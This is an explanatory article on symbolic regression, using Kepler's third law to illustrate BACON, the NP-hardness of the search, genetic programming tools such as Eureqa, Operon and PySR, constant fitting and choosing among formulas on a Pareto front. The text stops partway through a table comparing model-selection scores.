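# Symbolic regression: finding formulas in data as an interpretable alternative to black-box models

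## What symbolic regression does and how it differs from a black-box model

Symbolic regression is a branch of machine learning that searches for a mathematical formula that fits a dataset. The user supplies examples, each with inputs X and an output y, and a list of building blocks: variables, constants, operators such as + and ×, and functions such as the square root. The program combines these into a formula f and chooses its numerical constants so that f(X) is close to y. Ideally the formula is short enough for a person to read. The computer scientist John Koza popularised the approach in 1992 with genetic programming, which evolves a population of formulas, but attempts to make computers find laws in data go back to the 1970s, as Aldeia (2025) recounts in *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*.

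*Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (Virgolin and Pissis, 2022) defines the task formally. The search space F contains every formula that one can make by plugging the building blocks into one another. A loss function L measures how far a formula's outputs f(X) are from the observed outputs y, and the task is to find the formula f in F with the smallest L(y, f(X)). Many programs add a penalty λ·C(f) to the loss, where C(f) is the formula's complexity, usually a count of its parts, and λ sets how much each extra part adds to the penalty.

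### Three ways to fit six planets

The six planets that Johannes Kepler knew make a convenient example. Each planet's distance from the Sun, a, is in Earth–Sun distances, and its period, T, the time it takes to go round the Sun, is in years. The distances below are the astronomer Tycho Brahe's, which Heeffer's *Models of Scientific Discovery* lists. The periods are modern values, which *Rediscovering Kepler's Third Law* (Wolfram, 2019) gives for the planets out to Jupiter.

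| Planet | a | T | Best straight line | a·√a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | −1.00 | 0.241 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 0.07 | 0.615 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.95 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 2.62 | 1.881 |
| Jupiter | 5.202 | 11.86 | 14.31 | 11.86 |
| Saturn | 9.539 | 29.46 | 28.10 | 29.46 |

In linear regression, the analyst chooses the form T = b·a + c in advance and uses the data only to estimate b and c. The best-fitting line here is T = 3.18a − 2.23, which gives Mercury a period of minus one year.

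A neural network is not this rigid. Even one with a single layer of ten hidden units has 31 adjustable numbers, and with suitable training its curve would pass close to all six points. But the trained network is just those numbers and a rule for combining them, and nobody could tell from reading them that doubling a planet's distance multiplies its period by 2.83. Networks in practical use have millions of such numbers or more. A model is called a black box when its computation is too large to follow by reading it.

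Like a neural network, symbolic regression doesn't fix the form of the relationship in advance, but it returns a formula. *AI Descartes* (Cornelio, Dash and colleagues, 2021) makes the same comparison and adds that symbolic regression typically needs less data than a neural network. For planetary orbits, the formula is T = a·√a, Kepler's third law, where T is the orbital period in years and a is the semi-major axis in astronomical units.

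Most programs store a formula as an expression tree, with operators at the inner nodes and variables or constants at the leaves. The tree for a·√a has a multiplication sign at the top. Its left branch is a leaf, a, and its right branch is a square-root sign with another leaf, a, below it. The tree has four nodes, so by the usual count the formula has a complexity of 4. The computer evaluates the formula from the leaves upwards. The tree also makes formulas easy to alter, since replacing one branch with another always produces a valid formula.

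### BACON and Kepler's law

The computer scientist Pat Langley began a series of programs called BACON in the late 1970s and continued it into the 1980s with Gary Bradshaw, Herbert Simon and Jan Zytkow. *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery* (Langley and Zytkow, 1988) describes the core of BACON as three rules. If two quantities rise together, BACON computes their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, it computes their product. If a quantity stays nearly constant, it proposes that the quantity always has that value. BACON treats each new ratio or product like a measured quantity, so it can apply the rules again to their results.

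Applying the rules to the planets takes three steps. Distance (a) and period (T) rise together, so the first step is to take their ratio, a/T. That ratio falls as a rises, so the second step is to multiply the two, which gives a²/T. Because a²/T rises as a/T falls, the third step is to multiply them, which gives a³/T².

| Planet | a/T | a²/T | a³/T² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
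| Venus | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

BACON found Kepler's third law by searching for a combination of a planet's orbital distance a and period T that stays constant, which is a³/T². It never needed a square root, because it left the reader to solve for T, which is proportional to a√a. Later versions of the program also found Coulomb's law, Ohm's law and the ideal gas law. Researchers still use the planets as a check. In *Unsupervised Symbolic Anomaly Detection* (2026), a program called SYRAN found the same constant from the orbits of 13 planets and dwarf planets.

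Miller and Banerjee (2025), in *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data*, rebuilt the program and made its tolerance for "nearly constant" explicit. A quantity counts as constant if every value lies within a set fraction of the mean. The values 0.80, 0.95 and 1.25 pass at a tolerance of 30% and fail at 15%, so a person's choice of tolerance affects which laws the program finds.

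BACON's makers also presented it as an account of how scientists discover laws, but the evidence for this is weaker. Heeffer points out that the first version worked on three invented planets, with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27, and that a later version received each planet's angular motion in a form that appears nowhere in Kepler's tables. Kepler had Brahe's observations for seventeen years before he found the law in 1618, and Heeffer argues that he tested mathematical proportions against the data, guided by a belief that God had ordered the universe geometrically. *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* offers some support for the makers' claim. It describes an experiment in which fourteen people received the planetary figures without being told what they were. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close, using rules of thumb much like BACON's.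 But they were given the two relevant columns, while Kepler had to work out which two to compare.

### Why the search is hard

BACON is fast because its rules reach few formulas. Miller and Banerjee count only ten combinations of powers of two variables in a run just long enough to find Kepler's law. A program that searches formulas in general must consider far more.

Suppose a program builds formulas from 4 binary operators (+, −, ×, ÷) and 3 possible leaves, say two variables and one constant. *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (Lample and Charton, 2019) gives the general rule for counting them. A tree with n binary operators has n + 1 leaves, and the number of possible shapes is the nth Catalan number, which is 42 for n = 5. Each of the five operator positions can hold any of 4 operators, and each of the six leaves can hold any of 3 symbols. That makes 42 × 4⁵ × 3⁶, or about 31 million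 trees, before the program has fitted any constants. With ten operators, there are about 3 × 10¹⁵. Many of these trees are duplicates, since x + y and y + x count separately, but detecting them takes computation.

The list of building blocks matters as much as the length of the formula. No combination of +, −, × and ÷ applied to a and constants equals a·√a, so a search for T that uses only those four operators can't find Kepler's law. Adding the square root makes it possible to find the law, but also increases the number of formulas to search.

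A large space of formulas can still be easy to search if there is a shortcut. Virgolin and Pissis proved that symbolic regression is NP-hard, so a fast method guaranteed to find the best formula in every case would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems for which none is known. A method is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method with this guarantee exists.

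Virgolin and Pissis prove that symbolic regression is NP-hard by showing that it can encode a puzzle about weights. Suppose there are unlimited parcels of 6, 9 and 20 kilograms. Some selection weighs exactly 44 kilograms (one of 20 and four of 6), but none weighs exactly 43. Deciding whether a total can be reached is known to be NP-hard when there are many different weights and large totals. To turn the puzzle into symbolic regression, they use a single data point with inputs x₁ = 6, x₂ = 9 and x₃ = 20 and output y = 43, and allow only addition. Every formula is then a sum of parcels, such as x₁ + x₁ + x₃, and a formula with zero error exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Anyone who could always find the best formula quickly could therefore solve the puzzle quickly. The proof still holds if formulas can include arbitrary constants, because adding a second data point where all the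 inputs and the output are zero forces any added constant to be zero.

Song and colleagues, in *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024), regard this argument as limited and offer a different one, which represents the whole space of expressions as a graph. Their objection is weaker than it may seem, because Virgolin and Pissis count the list of building blocks as part of the problem, so a method that handled every list would have to handle theirs. Virgolin and Pissis's proof does leave open how hard the problem is with a fixed, richer set of operators. A worst-case result also doesn't imply that the formulas scientists look for are among the hard cases. In practice, the result means that every existing method gives something up. Some, including genetic programming, search by rules of thumb and cannot guarantee the best formula, while others guarantee it but only within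 a small part of the space.

### Why data never single out one formula

Even a program that could search the whole space of formulas could not determine from the data alone which one was right, because infinitely many formulas fit any finite dataset. For the planets, we can add to a·√a any constant multiple of the product (a − 0.387)(a − 0.723)(a − 1)(a − 1.524)(a − 5.202)(a − 9.539). The product is zero at each of the six planets' distances, so the new formula gives the same six periods, but between the planets and beyond Saturn it can give almost any value.

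That rival is long and ugly, and a preference for short formulas disposes of it. Others are harder to dismiss. Heeffer noticed that BACON's three invented planets also lie exactly on the curve

P = (11/60)·D² + (17/12)·D − 6/10,

where D is the distance and P the period. This is an ordinary quadratic, which many people would consider simpler than a law with a fractional power. The two agree at distances 1, 4 and 9. At a distance of 16, Kepler's law gives a period of 64 and the quadratic gives 69. Heeffer's explanation for why BACON found Kepler's law and missed the quadratic is that its authors had set up the rules to find Kepler's law. One can put this more charitably, since every program must favour some formulas over others, but the preference does come from the program's design and not from the data.

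Noise makes the right formula harder to identify. If the measurements were perfect, the right formula would fit every point exactly, and the analyst could discard any formula that didn't. With noise, even the right formula misses points, and a wrong one may have a smaller error. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *AutoSR* that formulas with almost the same error on the observed data can behave very differently outside it.

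Cornelio and colleagues tested their program on binary stars, pairs of stars that orbit each other. The formula T = a·√a isn't enough for them because the period also depends on the two masses, m₁ and m₂. (In the solar system, the Sun is so much heavier than the planets that the total mass hardly varies and can be absorbed into the choice of units.) Newton's theory gives a period proportional to √(d³/(m₁ + m₂)), where d is the distance between the stars. The program proposed √(d³/(0.9967m₁ + m₂)), which is very nearly right and had a largest error of 0.53% on the data. It also proposed a much more complicated formula, with terms such as m₁³m₂², whose largest error was only 0.15%. When the researchers checked the candidates against Newton's theory over a much wider range of distances and masses, the complicated formula failed for all three variables and the simple one held up. A scientist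 studying a new phenomenon often has no theory to make this check against.

Without a theory, the usual safeguard is to fit a formula on one part of the data, the training data, and check its predictions on another part, the test data, which the search never uses. The normalised mean squared error, or NMSE, is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the target, so a perfect fit scores 0 and always guessing the average scores 1. R² is one minus the NMSE, so a perfect fit scores 1. Symbolic recovery requires the formula to be algebraically equivalent to the one that generated the data, up to whatever constants the benchmark allows. A formula can fit closely without meeting this standard, even on six planets, where the straight line that gives Mercury a negative year has an R² of 0.985.

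### The case for readable models

A scientist may want a formula for its own sake, while other people want one because they have to answer for a decision. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that where the stakes are high, as in medicine or criminal justice, people should use models that are readable from the start. She objected to the common practice of running a black-box model and explaining it afterwards, because the explanation can misdescribe what the model computes. She also disputed the assumption that a readable model must be less accurate.

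Virgolin and Pissis make a similar case for symbolic regression in particular, as a route to safe and responsible use of machine learning in high-stakes settings. Aldeia cites a readable scoring equation that researchers derived from electronic health records to predict which patients have treatment-resistant hypertension. By Rudin's argument, a doctor who can see such a formula will understand its behaviour better than that of a black-box model and will catch mistakes the black box would hide, with little or no loss of accuracy. Experiments can test these predictions about both doctors and formulas.

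## Genetic programming: evolving a population of formulas

Genetic programming searches for formulas by imitating natural selection. It keeps a population of formulas, gives more offspring to those that fit the data best, and makes each offspring by recombining or altering its parents. Researchers evolved small programs in the 1980s, and Koza's 1992 book gave the method its standard form. In *Zobrist Hash-based Duplicate Detection in Symbolic Regression*, Burlacu (2025) calls genetic programming the most successful approach to symbolic regression, though he is also the lead author of Operon, one of the main programs that use it.

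### Koza's algorithm

The user first chooses the building blocks, a fitness measure, a population size and a stopping rule. For the planets, the building blocks could be a, random constants, the four arithmetic operators and the square root. The fitness measure could be the mean squared error between a formula's predicted periods and the real ones, so lower is better.

The program then fills the population with random trees. Koza grew half of them by placing operators at every node down to a depth limit and then adding leaves, so all the branches were equally long. For the other half, the program could pick a leaf at any point, so some branches stopped early. He also varied the depth limit so that the initial trees had many sizes and shapes.

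Next the program evaluates every formula on the data. Here are two that might turn up, with two others that they can produce:

| Formula | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| a × (a + 1) | 912 |
| √a − 0.2 | 134 |
| (a + 1) − 0.2 | 67 |
| a × √a | under 0.00001 |

The two formulas at the top do worse than guessing the average period for every planet, which gives an error of 113.

The program usually chooses parents by tournament. It draws a few formulas at random, and the one with the lowest error becomes a parent. It repeats this for every parent it needs, so a good formula can be a parent many times. Because only the ranking counts, an exceptionally good formula can't take over the population at once, and a mediocre one still becomes a parent when the others drawn with it are worse. Both √a − 0.2 and a × (a + 1) could therefore become parents in an early generation.

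Crossover then combines them by picking a random node in each formula's tree and swapping the branches that start there. The tree for a × (a + 1) has a multiplication sign at the top, with the leaf a and the branch a + 1 below it. The tree for √a − 0.2 has a minus sign at the top, with the branch √a and the leaf 0.2 below it. If the program picks the plus sign and the square root, a + 1 and √a change places. One offspring is a × √a, which is Kepler's third law, and the other is (a + 1) − 0.2, which also fits better than both parents.

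The trees have five nodes and four nodes, so with uniform picks the chance of this particular swap is 1 in 20. Koza recommended picking operators 90% of the time, because uniform picks mostly swap single leaves, and that raises the chance to about 1 in 5. A near miss can also help. Replacing a + 1 with the whole of √a − 0.2 gives a × (√a − 0.2), whose error of 0.8 is already lower than the best straight line's 1.7. The argument for crossover is that good formulas contain useful parts, which the search can reuse. The example also shows a weakness of this argument, since one could not tell from the parents' errors that each contained half of the law.

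Mutation changes a single formula. The program may replace a random branch with a new random tree, or swap one node for another that takes the same number of inputs, turning a + b into a × b. Mutation can bring back a building block that the population has lost, such as the square root, which crossover alone cannot do. In the classic settings, crossover produces 90% or more of the offspring and mutation about 1%.

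The offspring replace the old population, and the cycle repeats for a fixed number of generations or until a formula's error falls below a threshold. Many programs also copy the best formula so far into each new generation so that crossover can't destroy it.

### What goes wrong, and the usual remedies

Trees tend to grow during a run, and after a while the extra branches stop improving the fit. This is usually called bloat, which *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) defines, after an earlier textbook, as "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness". Bloated trees use memory and slow evaluation. They can also become impossible to interpret, as *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) points out, which defeats the purpose of using symbolic regression instead of a black-box model.

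*Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming* (2013) compares several competing explanations for why trees grow. One is that a formula has many more long versions than short ones. For example, a·√a can also be written as a·√a + (a − a), and so on without end, so changes that don't affect the fit tend to make trees longer. Another is that crossover produces many tiny trees that fit badly and leave no offspring, so the survivors are larger than average.

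The simplest remedy is a hard limit on size or depth. Koza also suggested the complexity penalty λ·C(f), which he called parsimony pressure. But λ, the penalty for each extra node, is hard to choose. On the planetary data, the one-node formula T = a has an error of 74, while Kepler's law has three more nodes and almost no error, so with any λ above 25, T = a would rank higher. *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012) describes the cruder Tarpeian method, which gives a bad score to a random share of the larger-than-average trees without evaluating them. This saves time but can discard a good formula. Many current programs avoid choosing λ by treating error and size as separate goals and keeping the Pareto front, the formulas for which no other candidate is better on one goal without being worse on the other.

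Counting nodes doesn't show which ones matter. In a·√a + 0.00001·(a + 1), six of the ten nodes contribute almost nothing because the fitted constant 0.00001 makes their effect tiny. *From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models* (2026) argues that a size penalty applied during the search may fail to reveal the simpler formula inside such an expression. Aldeia's partial remedy is to store subtrees according to the values they produce on the data and replace a long one with a shorter one whose values are nearly the same.

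Populations also lose diversity. Burlacu simulated tournaments of various sizes and found that at least 40% of the population leaves no offspring in each generation. The formulas soon become close relatives, and crossing two nearly identical trees mostly gives the same tree again. In his experiments, most of the diversity was lost in the first few generations. More mutation helps, as does running several populations side by side. Aldeia studied another way of choosing parents, ε-lexicase selection, which goes through the data points in random order and at each one drops the formulas whose error isn't close to the best. The formula √a − 0.2 gives 0.65 for Venus, close to the true period of 0.615, but its large error on Saturn dominates its average error. Under ε-lexicase selection, it could still become a parent when Venus comes up early.

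Random trees also produce formulas that are undefined at some data points. The formula 1/(a − 1) is undefined for the Earth, and √(a − 1) is undefined for Mercury and Venus. Programs often use "protected" operators to keep the calculation going. *My JGAP page*, a programmer's notes on a Java library for genetic programming, gives a typical rule: any number divided by zero is 1. Under this rule, a/(a − 1) gives the Earth the correct period of one year, but only because the programmer chose that value. Anyone who doesn't know the rule will misread the formula. The alternative is to give invalid formulas such a bad score that they never become parents. Neither approach catches 1/(a − 3), which has a value at all six planets but goes to infinity between Mars and Jupiter.

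The results also depend on the settings and on luck. Strong selection can make the population converge early on a mediocre formula, while weak selection lets the search wander, and the best balance varies from problem to problem. In one of Burlacu's experiments on the flow of water in rough pipes, 100 runs with the same settings had a median R² of 0.986 on the test data but a standard deviation of 0.208, so some of them failed badly. Researchers therefore repeat their runs, and they should report the spread.

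### Eureqa and the search for conserved quantities

In 2009, Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University used genetic programming to look for laws of motion. Their paper, *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, describes experiments with single and double pendulums and with carts attached to springs on an air track. They recorded the motion with tracking cameras and computed velocities and accelerations from the positions.

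These data had no column for a formula to predict. Schmidt and Lipson wanted a conserved quantity, such as energy, whose value stays the same while the object moves. BACON had found Kepler's law by looking for a combination that was nearly constant, but a search over all formulas can't use that rule, because too many formulas satisfy it. If θ is the angle of a pendulum, sin²θ + cos²θ is always 1 and 7 + 0.0001·θ hardly changes, but neither formula describes how a pendulum moves.

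Their solution was to test each candidate by its derivatives. Let ω be the speed at which the angle θ changes. If a quantity f(θ, ω) stays constant during the motion, then the effect of a small change in θ must cancel the effect of the accompanying change in ω:

(∂f/∂θ)·Δθ + (∂f/∂ω)·Δω = 0, and therefore Δω/Δθ = −(∂f/∂θ) / (∂f/∂ω).

The left side of the second equation comes from the recording and the right side from the candidate formula, and the fitness measures how well they agree. For a pendulum, the energy is proportional to ½ω² − k·cos θ, where k depends on gravity and the pendulum's length. The derivatives with respect to θ and ω are k·sin θ and ω, so the formula predicts that Δω/Δθ is −k·sin θ/ω, which is true of an ideal pendulum. For sin²θ + cos²θ, both derivatives are zero, so the predicted ratio is undefined and the search can reject the formula. For 7 + 0.0001·θ, the derivative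 with respect to ω is zero, so the predicted ratio is infinite, which does not match the data.

This test gives the same ratio for energy and its square, which is also conserved, so the preference for short formulas has to decide between them. The program returned a short list of formulas of different lengths, and the researchers looked for familiar laws in it. They found energy laws for the pendulums and the oscillating carts, and force laws when the data included accelerations. The search took much longer for the double pendulum, and they sped it up by starting with terms from the laws of simpler systems.

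Schmidt and Lipson emphasised that the program had no prior knowledge of physics. It was given no formulas from physics, but people decided which quantities to supply, and the kind of law it found depended on whether these included velocities or accelerations. Heeffer's objection to BACON, that much of the discovery lay in the preparation, applies here in a weaker form.

The software, Eureqa, became free to download in November 2009, and more than 80,000 people downloaded it. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, Cranmer (2023) counts it among the tools that made symbolic regression practical on noisy scientific data, but says that it is now proprietary and that few scientists still use it.

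### Operon: fast evaluation and local fitting

Evaluating formulas takes up most of the time in a run, so faster evaluation lets the search test more formulas in the same time. Operon, which Burlacu, Kronberger and Kommenda released in 2020, gets much of its speed from the way it stores trees. Each tree is a single list in which the inputs come before the operator that uses them, and the top of the tree comes last (Kunjir, Popova and colleagues, 2026, *New Closed-Form Approximations in Statistical Mechanics Obtained by Symbolic Regression*).

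In this notation a × (a + 1) becomes the list a, a, 1, +, ×, and √a − 0.2 becomes a, √, 0.2, −. Every branch is an unbroken stretch of the list, so crossover only has to replace one stretch with another. Replacing a, 1, + with a, √ gives a, a, √, ×, which is a × √a. A computer can read such a list from left to right without jumping around in memory. Operon also applies each operation to a whole batch of data points at once, and according to *Symbolic Regression in Materials Science* (2022) it produces every offspring as a separate task, so the work spreads easily over many processor cores.

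The program's other strength is local fitting. Before scoring a formula, Operon adjusts its constants by a standard least-squares method, so a formula with the right structure doesn't lose a tournament because of a bad constant. It would turn a × (√a − 0.2) into Kepler's law by moving the 0.2 to almost zero. Kunjir and colleagues write the adjusted constants back into the formula, so its offspring inherit them. Users can also choose whether to admit every child to the population or only those that fit better than both their parents.

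Kunjir and colleagues used Operon to find a formula for the force needed to stretch a long flexible molecule such as DNA. No simple exact formula is known, and the approximation physicists commonly use, by Marko and Siggia, is off by up to 17%. Operon's formula has a maximum error of 0.05%, 18 times smaller than that of the best earlier approximation they considered. The data came from an exact numerical calculation and had no noise, which made the task easier than it would be with data from most experiments.

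Some systems store formulas in forms other than trees. Grammatical evolution stores each formula as a list of integers, each of which selects a grammar rule, until the formula is complete. Cartesian genetic programming places the operations on a grid and stores the connections between them, so several parts of a formula can use the same intermediate result.

### PySR: separate populations and an adaptive penalty

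PySR is a free program for scientists that Miles Cranmer first released in 2020. It evolves many populations separately (40 populations of 1,000 formulas each in the 2023 description), so one can settle on poor formulas without the rest doing the same. Occasionally it replaces about 5% of a population with formulas from the others and another 5% with formulas from a "hall of fame", which records the most accurate formula found so far at each complexity.

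PySR puts each population through a loop of three stages. In the "evolve" stage it runs tournaments of 12 formulas each, up to 300,000 of them in the 2023 description. It makes most offspring by mutation and only about 1% by crossover, almost the reverse of Koza's settings. In the "simplify" stage it rewrites formulas in shorter equivalent forms, and in the "optimise" stage it fits their constants.

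The search simplifies formulas only occasionally, because some useful formulas can be reached only through redundant ones. Cranmer gives the example of x·x − x·x, which a program that simplified at every step would immediately reduce to 0. Without that simplification, one more mutation can turn it into x·x − x·y, which may be exactly the formula needed.

When PySR adds a new formula to the population, it deletes the oldest one, whereas a classic program deletes the worst. If the worst is deleted, a good formula can stay for the whole run and fill the population with its descendants. In PySR, a formula lives on only if it keeps winning tournaments and leaving offspring. Cranmer took the idea of deleting by age from research on designing neural networks automatically, where it had kept the search from settling too early. Deleting by age doesn't lose the best formulas, because they stay on record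 in the hall of fame after they leave the population.

PySR also accepts some mutations that make a formula worse. The chance is e^(−Δ/(0.1·T)), where Δ is the increase in error and T is a temperature that falls from 1 to 0 during each evolve stage. PySR accepts a mutation that raises the error by 0.1 37% of the time when T is 1, and almost never when T is 0.1. The population therefore explores early in the stage, then narrows to the formulas that fit best.

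PySR's most unusual feature is its complexity penalty. With ordinary parsimony pressure, the user fixes the penalty for each extra node in advance. PySR counts how many formulas of each complexity have appeared recently, and multiplies a formula's error by a factor that grows with the count for its own complexity. Suppose the population has filled up with straight lines like 3.18·a − 2.23, which have five nodes. The penalty on five-node formulas rises, and a mediocre four-node formula, such as a × √1.2, starts to win tournaments it would have lost. A single mutation can then turn it into a × √a. The penalty keeps the number of formulas similar at every complexity, so the search always has both simple and complicated ones to work from. Cranmer reports that this seems to help when a search has settled on the wrong form, but he describes the benefit as a qualitative impression, not a test result.

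Cranmer did test the whole program on Kepler's law. PySR found it in all five runs. Operon never did, although each of its five runs got only a constant factor wrong. Cranmer acknowledges that he wrote PySR and knew best how to run it. But PySR also recovered the right form for all nine systems in a benchmark by Brum and colleagues, which *AutoSINDy* (2026) summarises.

Users still have to decide how long to search, and the right length depends on the problem. *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (2026) ran 40 populations for 50 iterations, with the complexity penalties switched off. *A Simple Analytic Distribution Function for Cosmological Dark Matter Haloes* (2026) found that the Pareto front stopped improving only after about 2,000 iterations, so 50 would have been far too few for that harder problem.

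### Genetic programming against exhaustive enumeration

The dark matter study also states, without testing it, that PySR is far more efficient than exhaustive search, which tries every formula up to a given size. *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues, 2024) does compare genetic programming with exhaustive search, though not using PySR, and finds that genetic programming performs poorly.

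They chose problems small enough for the computer to list every formula. Each had one input variable, six operators and a limit of 10 or 12 nodes. One dataset was on the friction of water in rough pipes, and the other related the acceleration of stars and gas in 147 galaxies to the pull of the visible matter. Many of the formulas were equivalent, so they used algebraic rules to reduce every formula to a standard form and removed the duplicates. This left 80,407 distinct formulas with up to 10 nodes and 1,083,803 with up to 12. At 10 nodes, there were about 50 times as many trees as distinct formulas. They fitted every distinct formula to the data, so they knew which one was best.

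For comparison, a simple genetic program called TinyGP evolved 100 formulas for 250 generations, 50 times for each dataset and size limit, and never found the best formula. The pipe test was repeated with Operon to check that TinyGP wasn't the problem. Operon did better but also missed the best formula.

| Pipe data, limit of 12 nodes | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Best formula that exists | 0.00146 |
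| Operon, best of 50 runs | 0.00168 |
| TinyGP, best of 50 runs | 0.00201 |
| Operon, average run | 0.00251 |
| TinyGP, average run | 0.00539 |

They also compared genetic programming with a random search that picked formulas from the list without repeats. On the pipe data, with formulas limited to 10 nodes, random search had to try about 100 formulas to have a 50% chance of reaching an easy target, while TinyGP had to try about 600. Overall, TinyGP needed roughly ten times as many formulas as random search to succeed as often.

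The main reason appears to be that TinyGP repeatedly tried the same formulas. Only 10 to 20% of the formulas it tried in a run were distinct on the pipe data, and about 10% on the galaxy data. With the shorter limits, around half the formulas in the pipe runs were equivalent to a single constant, such as p₁ + p₂, where both are numbers to be fitted.

The random search arguably had an unfair advantage, because it drew from a list that had taken 5 to 10 hours to compile and the comparison ignored the computation needed to fit constants. Exhaustive search tried up to 340 starting points for the constants of each formula, which took about five days on 320 processor cores for the galaxy data. TinyGP made one short attempt per formula. When Kronberger and colleagues counted every evaluation, genetic programming was much faster.

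The size of the search space is a stronger argument for genetic programming. The number of distinct formulas grew 13-fold between 10 and 12 nodes. At that rate, there would be about 36 billion with up to 20 nodes, and fitting them all to the galaxy data on the same machines would take about 450 years. Genetic programming can still search a space that large. With a limit of 20 nodes and a larger population, TinyGP's average error on the pipe data was 0.00133, lower than that of any formula with 12 nodes or fewer. On the galaxy data, though, its best 20-node result still fitted worse than the best 12-node formula, so the larger space did not always make up for the inefficient search.

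Enumeration is also improving. Zhang and colleagues mention a recent method that evaluates many formulas together, computing their shared branches only once. Still, *ERBench* (2026) notes that straightforward enumeration works only for formulas too small to be practical, and that every known method recovers fewer formulas as the formulas get more complex.

It is less clear whether the repetition does any harm. Some researchers think that a population needs to pass through equivalent formulas to reach better ones, as in Cranmer's x·x − x·x example, and Kronberger and colleagues leave the question open. Burlacu made Operon store the scores of trees it had already tried. Depending on how much constant fitting Operon did, this saved 44 to 60% of the evaluations, and average speed rose by up to 34% with no loss of accuracy. His method avoids rescoring repeated trees but doesn't prevent the repeats,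 and it treats a + 1 and 1 + a as different.

de França (2025), in *Improving Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression with Equality Graphs*, went further. His program stores every formula it has tried together with its equivalent forms, and steers crossover and mutation away from all of them. For small formulas, this was enough to make a simple genetic program competitive with PySR and Operon at no extra computational cost. That suggests that at small sizes most of the repetition is waste. Kronberger and colleagues did not test the sizes people often use, up to 100 nodes and with many variables, so it is unknown whether genetic programming repeats itself as much there.

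## Fitting the constants and deciding how complex a formula to keep

Operon fits a formula's constants before scoring it. This matters, for example, when the planets' periods are in days rather than years. The formula a·√a then gives Mercury a period of 0.24 days instead of 88, and its mean squared error over the six planets is 22.4 million. Guessing the average period for every planet gives an error of 15.0 million, and the best straight line gives about 0.23 million. A search that compared these formulas without first fitting a constant to a·√a would discard Kepler's law, which lacks only the factor 365.25.

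### Fitting the constants

The cheapest remedy is linear scaling, which Keijzer (2003) proposed in *Improving Symbolic Regression with Interval Arithmetic and Linear Scaling*. Before computing the error of a formula f, the program replaces it with p + q·f and works out the best values of p and q. As in ordinary linear regression, these have an exact solution:

q = Σ(f − f̄)(T − T̄) / Σ(f − f̄)², and p = T̄ − q·f̄,

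where the bars stand for averages over the data. For a·√a with periods in days, this gives q = 365.22 and p = −0.15, and the error falls from 22.4 million to 0.3. The program can now judge the formula by its shape.

Keijzer (2004) proved in *Scaled Symbolic Regression* that scaling should help on most problems and do no harm on the rest. The fit can always choose p = 0 and q = 1, which leaves the formula unchanged, so the scaled error can't exceed the original error. It can also set q to 0 and p to the target's average, so the scaled error can't exceed the target's variance. Both limits apply only to the data used for the fit, so a scaled formula can still predict new points badly.

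The 2003 paper also proposes using interval arithmetic to reject formulas that are undefined somewhere between the data points, such as 1/(a − 3). The program works out the range of values that each branch can take. If a runs from 0.387 to 9.539, then a − 3 runs from −2.613 to 6.539. That range includes zero, so the program rejects the formula even though no planet in the data is at a distance of 3.

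Linear scaling can't fit constants inside a formula, such as θ in a^θ, so programs fit these with iterative methods such as BFGS or nonlinear least squares. These methods start from a guess, calculate how the error changes with each constant, and move the constants in the direction that reduces the error. They use an estimate of the error's curvature to set how far to move, and repeat these steps until the error stops falling. On the planetary data in years, the best θ is 1.49996.

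These methods only move to values that reduce the error, so they can stop at a value that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Formulas such as sin(θ·a) have many such values. The usual remedy is to start from several random guesses and keep the best result. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2022) uses up to 30 starts per formula and stops early once five of them agree closely. When the whole procedure was repeated on the 100 best formulas for one dataset, only 1.7% of the repeats gave a clearly different answer.

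Aldeia compared four ways of combining linear and nonlinear fitting inside a genetic program and found that fitting constants improved accuracy but increased running time and formula size.

### Four candidates on a Pareto front

With the constants fitted, the program can compare formulas of different sizes. Here are four candidates for the planets, with periods in years again:

| Formula | Complexity | Fitted constants | Mean squared error |
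|---|---|---|---|
| 7.51 | 1 | 1 | 112.5 |
| 2.84·a | 3 | 1 | 4.38 |
| a·√a | 4 | 0 | 0.0000040 |
| a·√a − 0.000305·a − 0.000069 | 10 | 2 | 0.0000020 |

Each formula is more accurate than every shorter one, so all four are on the Pareto front. (If T = a were a candidate, it would displace the constant, since it also has one node and fits better.) The two extra terms in the ten-node formula halve the error but never change a period by more than 0.003 years. The data give the periods of Jupiter and Saturn only to the nearest 0.01 years, so the extra terms are fitting rounding errors.

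The Pareto front doesn't show how much extra accuracy justifies an extra node. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, complains that researchers usually decide this with rules that have no rigorous justification and can radically alter the result.

One such rule is to hold out some data as a validation set. If we fit the formulas to the five inner planets and predict Saturn's period, 2.84·a becomes 2.13·a and misses by 9 years. Kepler's law misses by 0.0015 years and the ten-node formula by 0.0078, even though the ten-node formula's error on the five inner planets is over 100 times smaller. We would therefore choose Kepler's law. But if we hold out Jupiter instead, we would choose the ten-node formula, which misses by 0.0039 years against 0.0047 for Kepler's law. With so few points, the choice depends on which one we hold out.

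Other rules compute a number for each formula from its error and its size:

| Formula | PySR's score (higher is better) | BIC (lower is better) | Description length (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.51 | none | 30.1 | 15.4 |
| 2.84·a | 1.6 | 10.7 | 9.9 |
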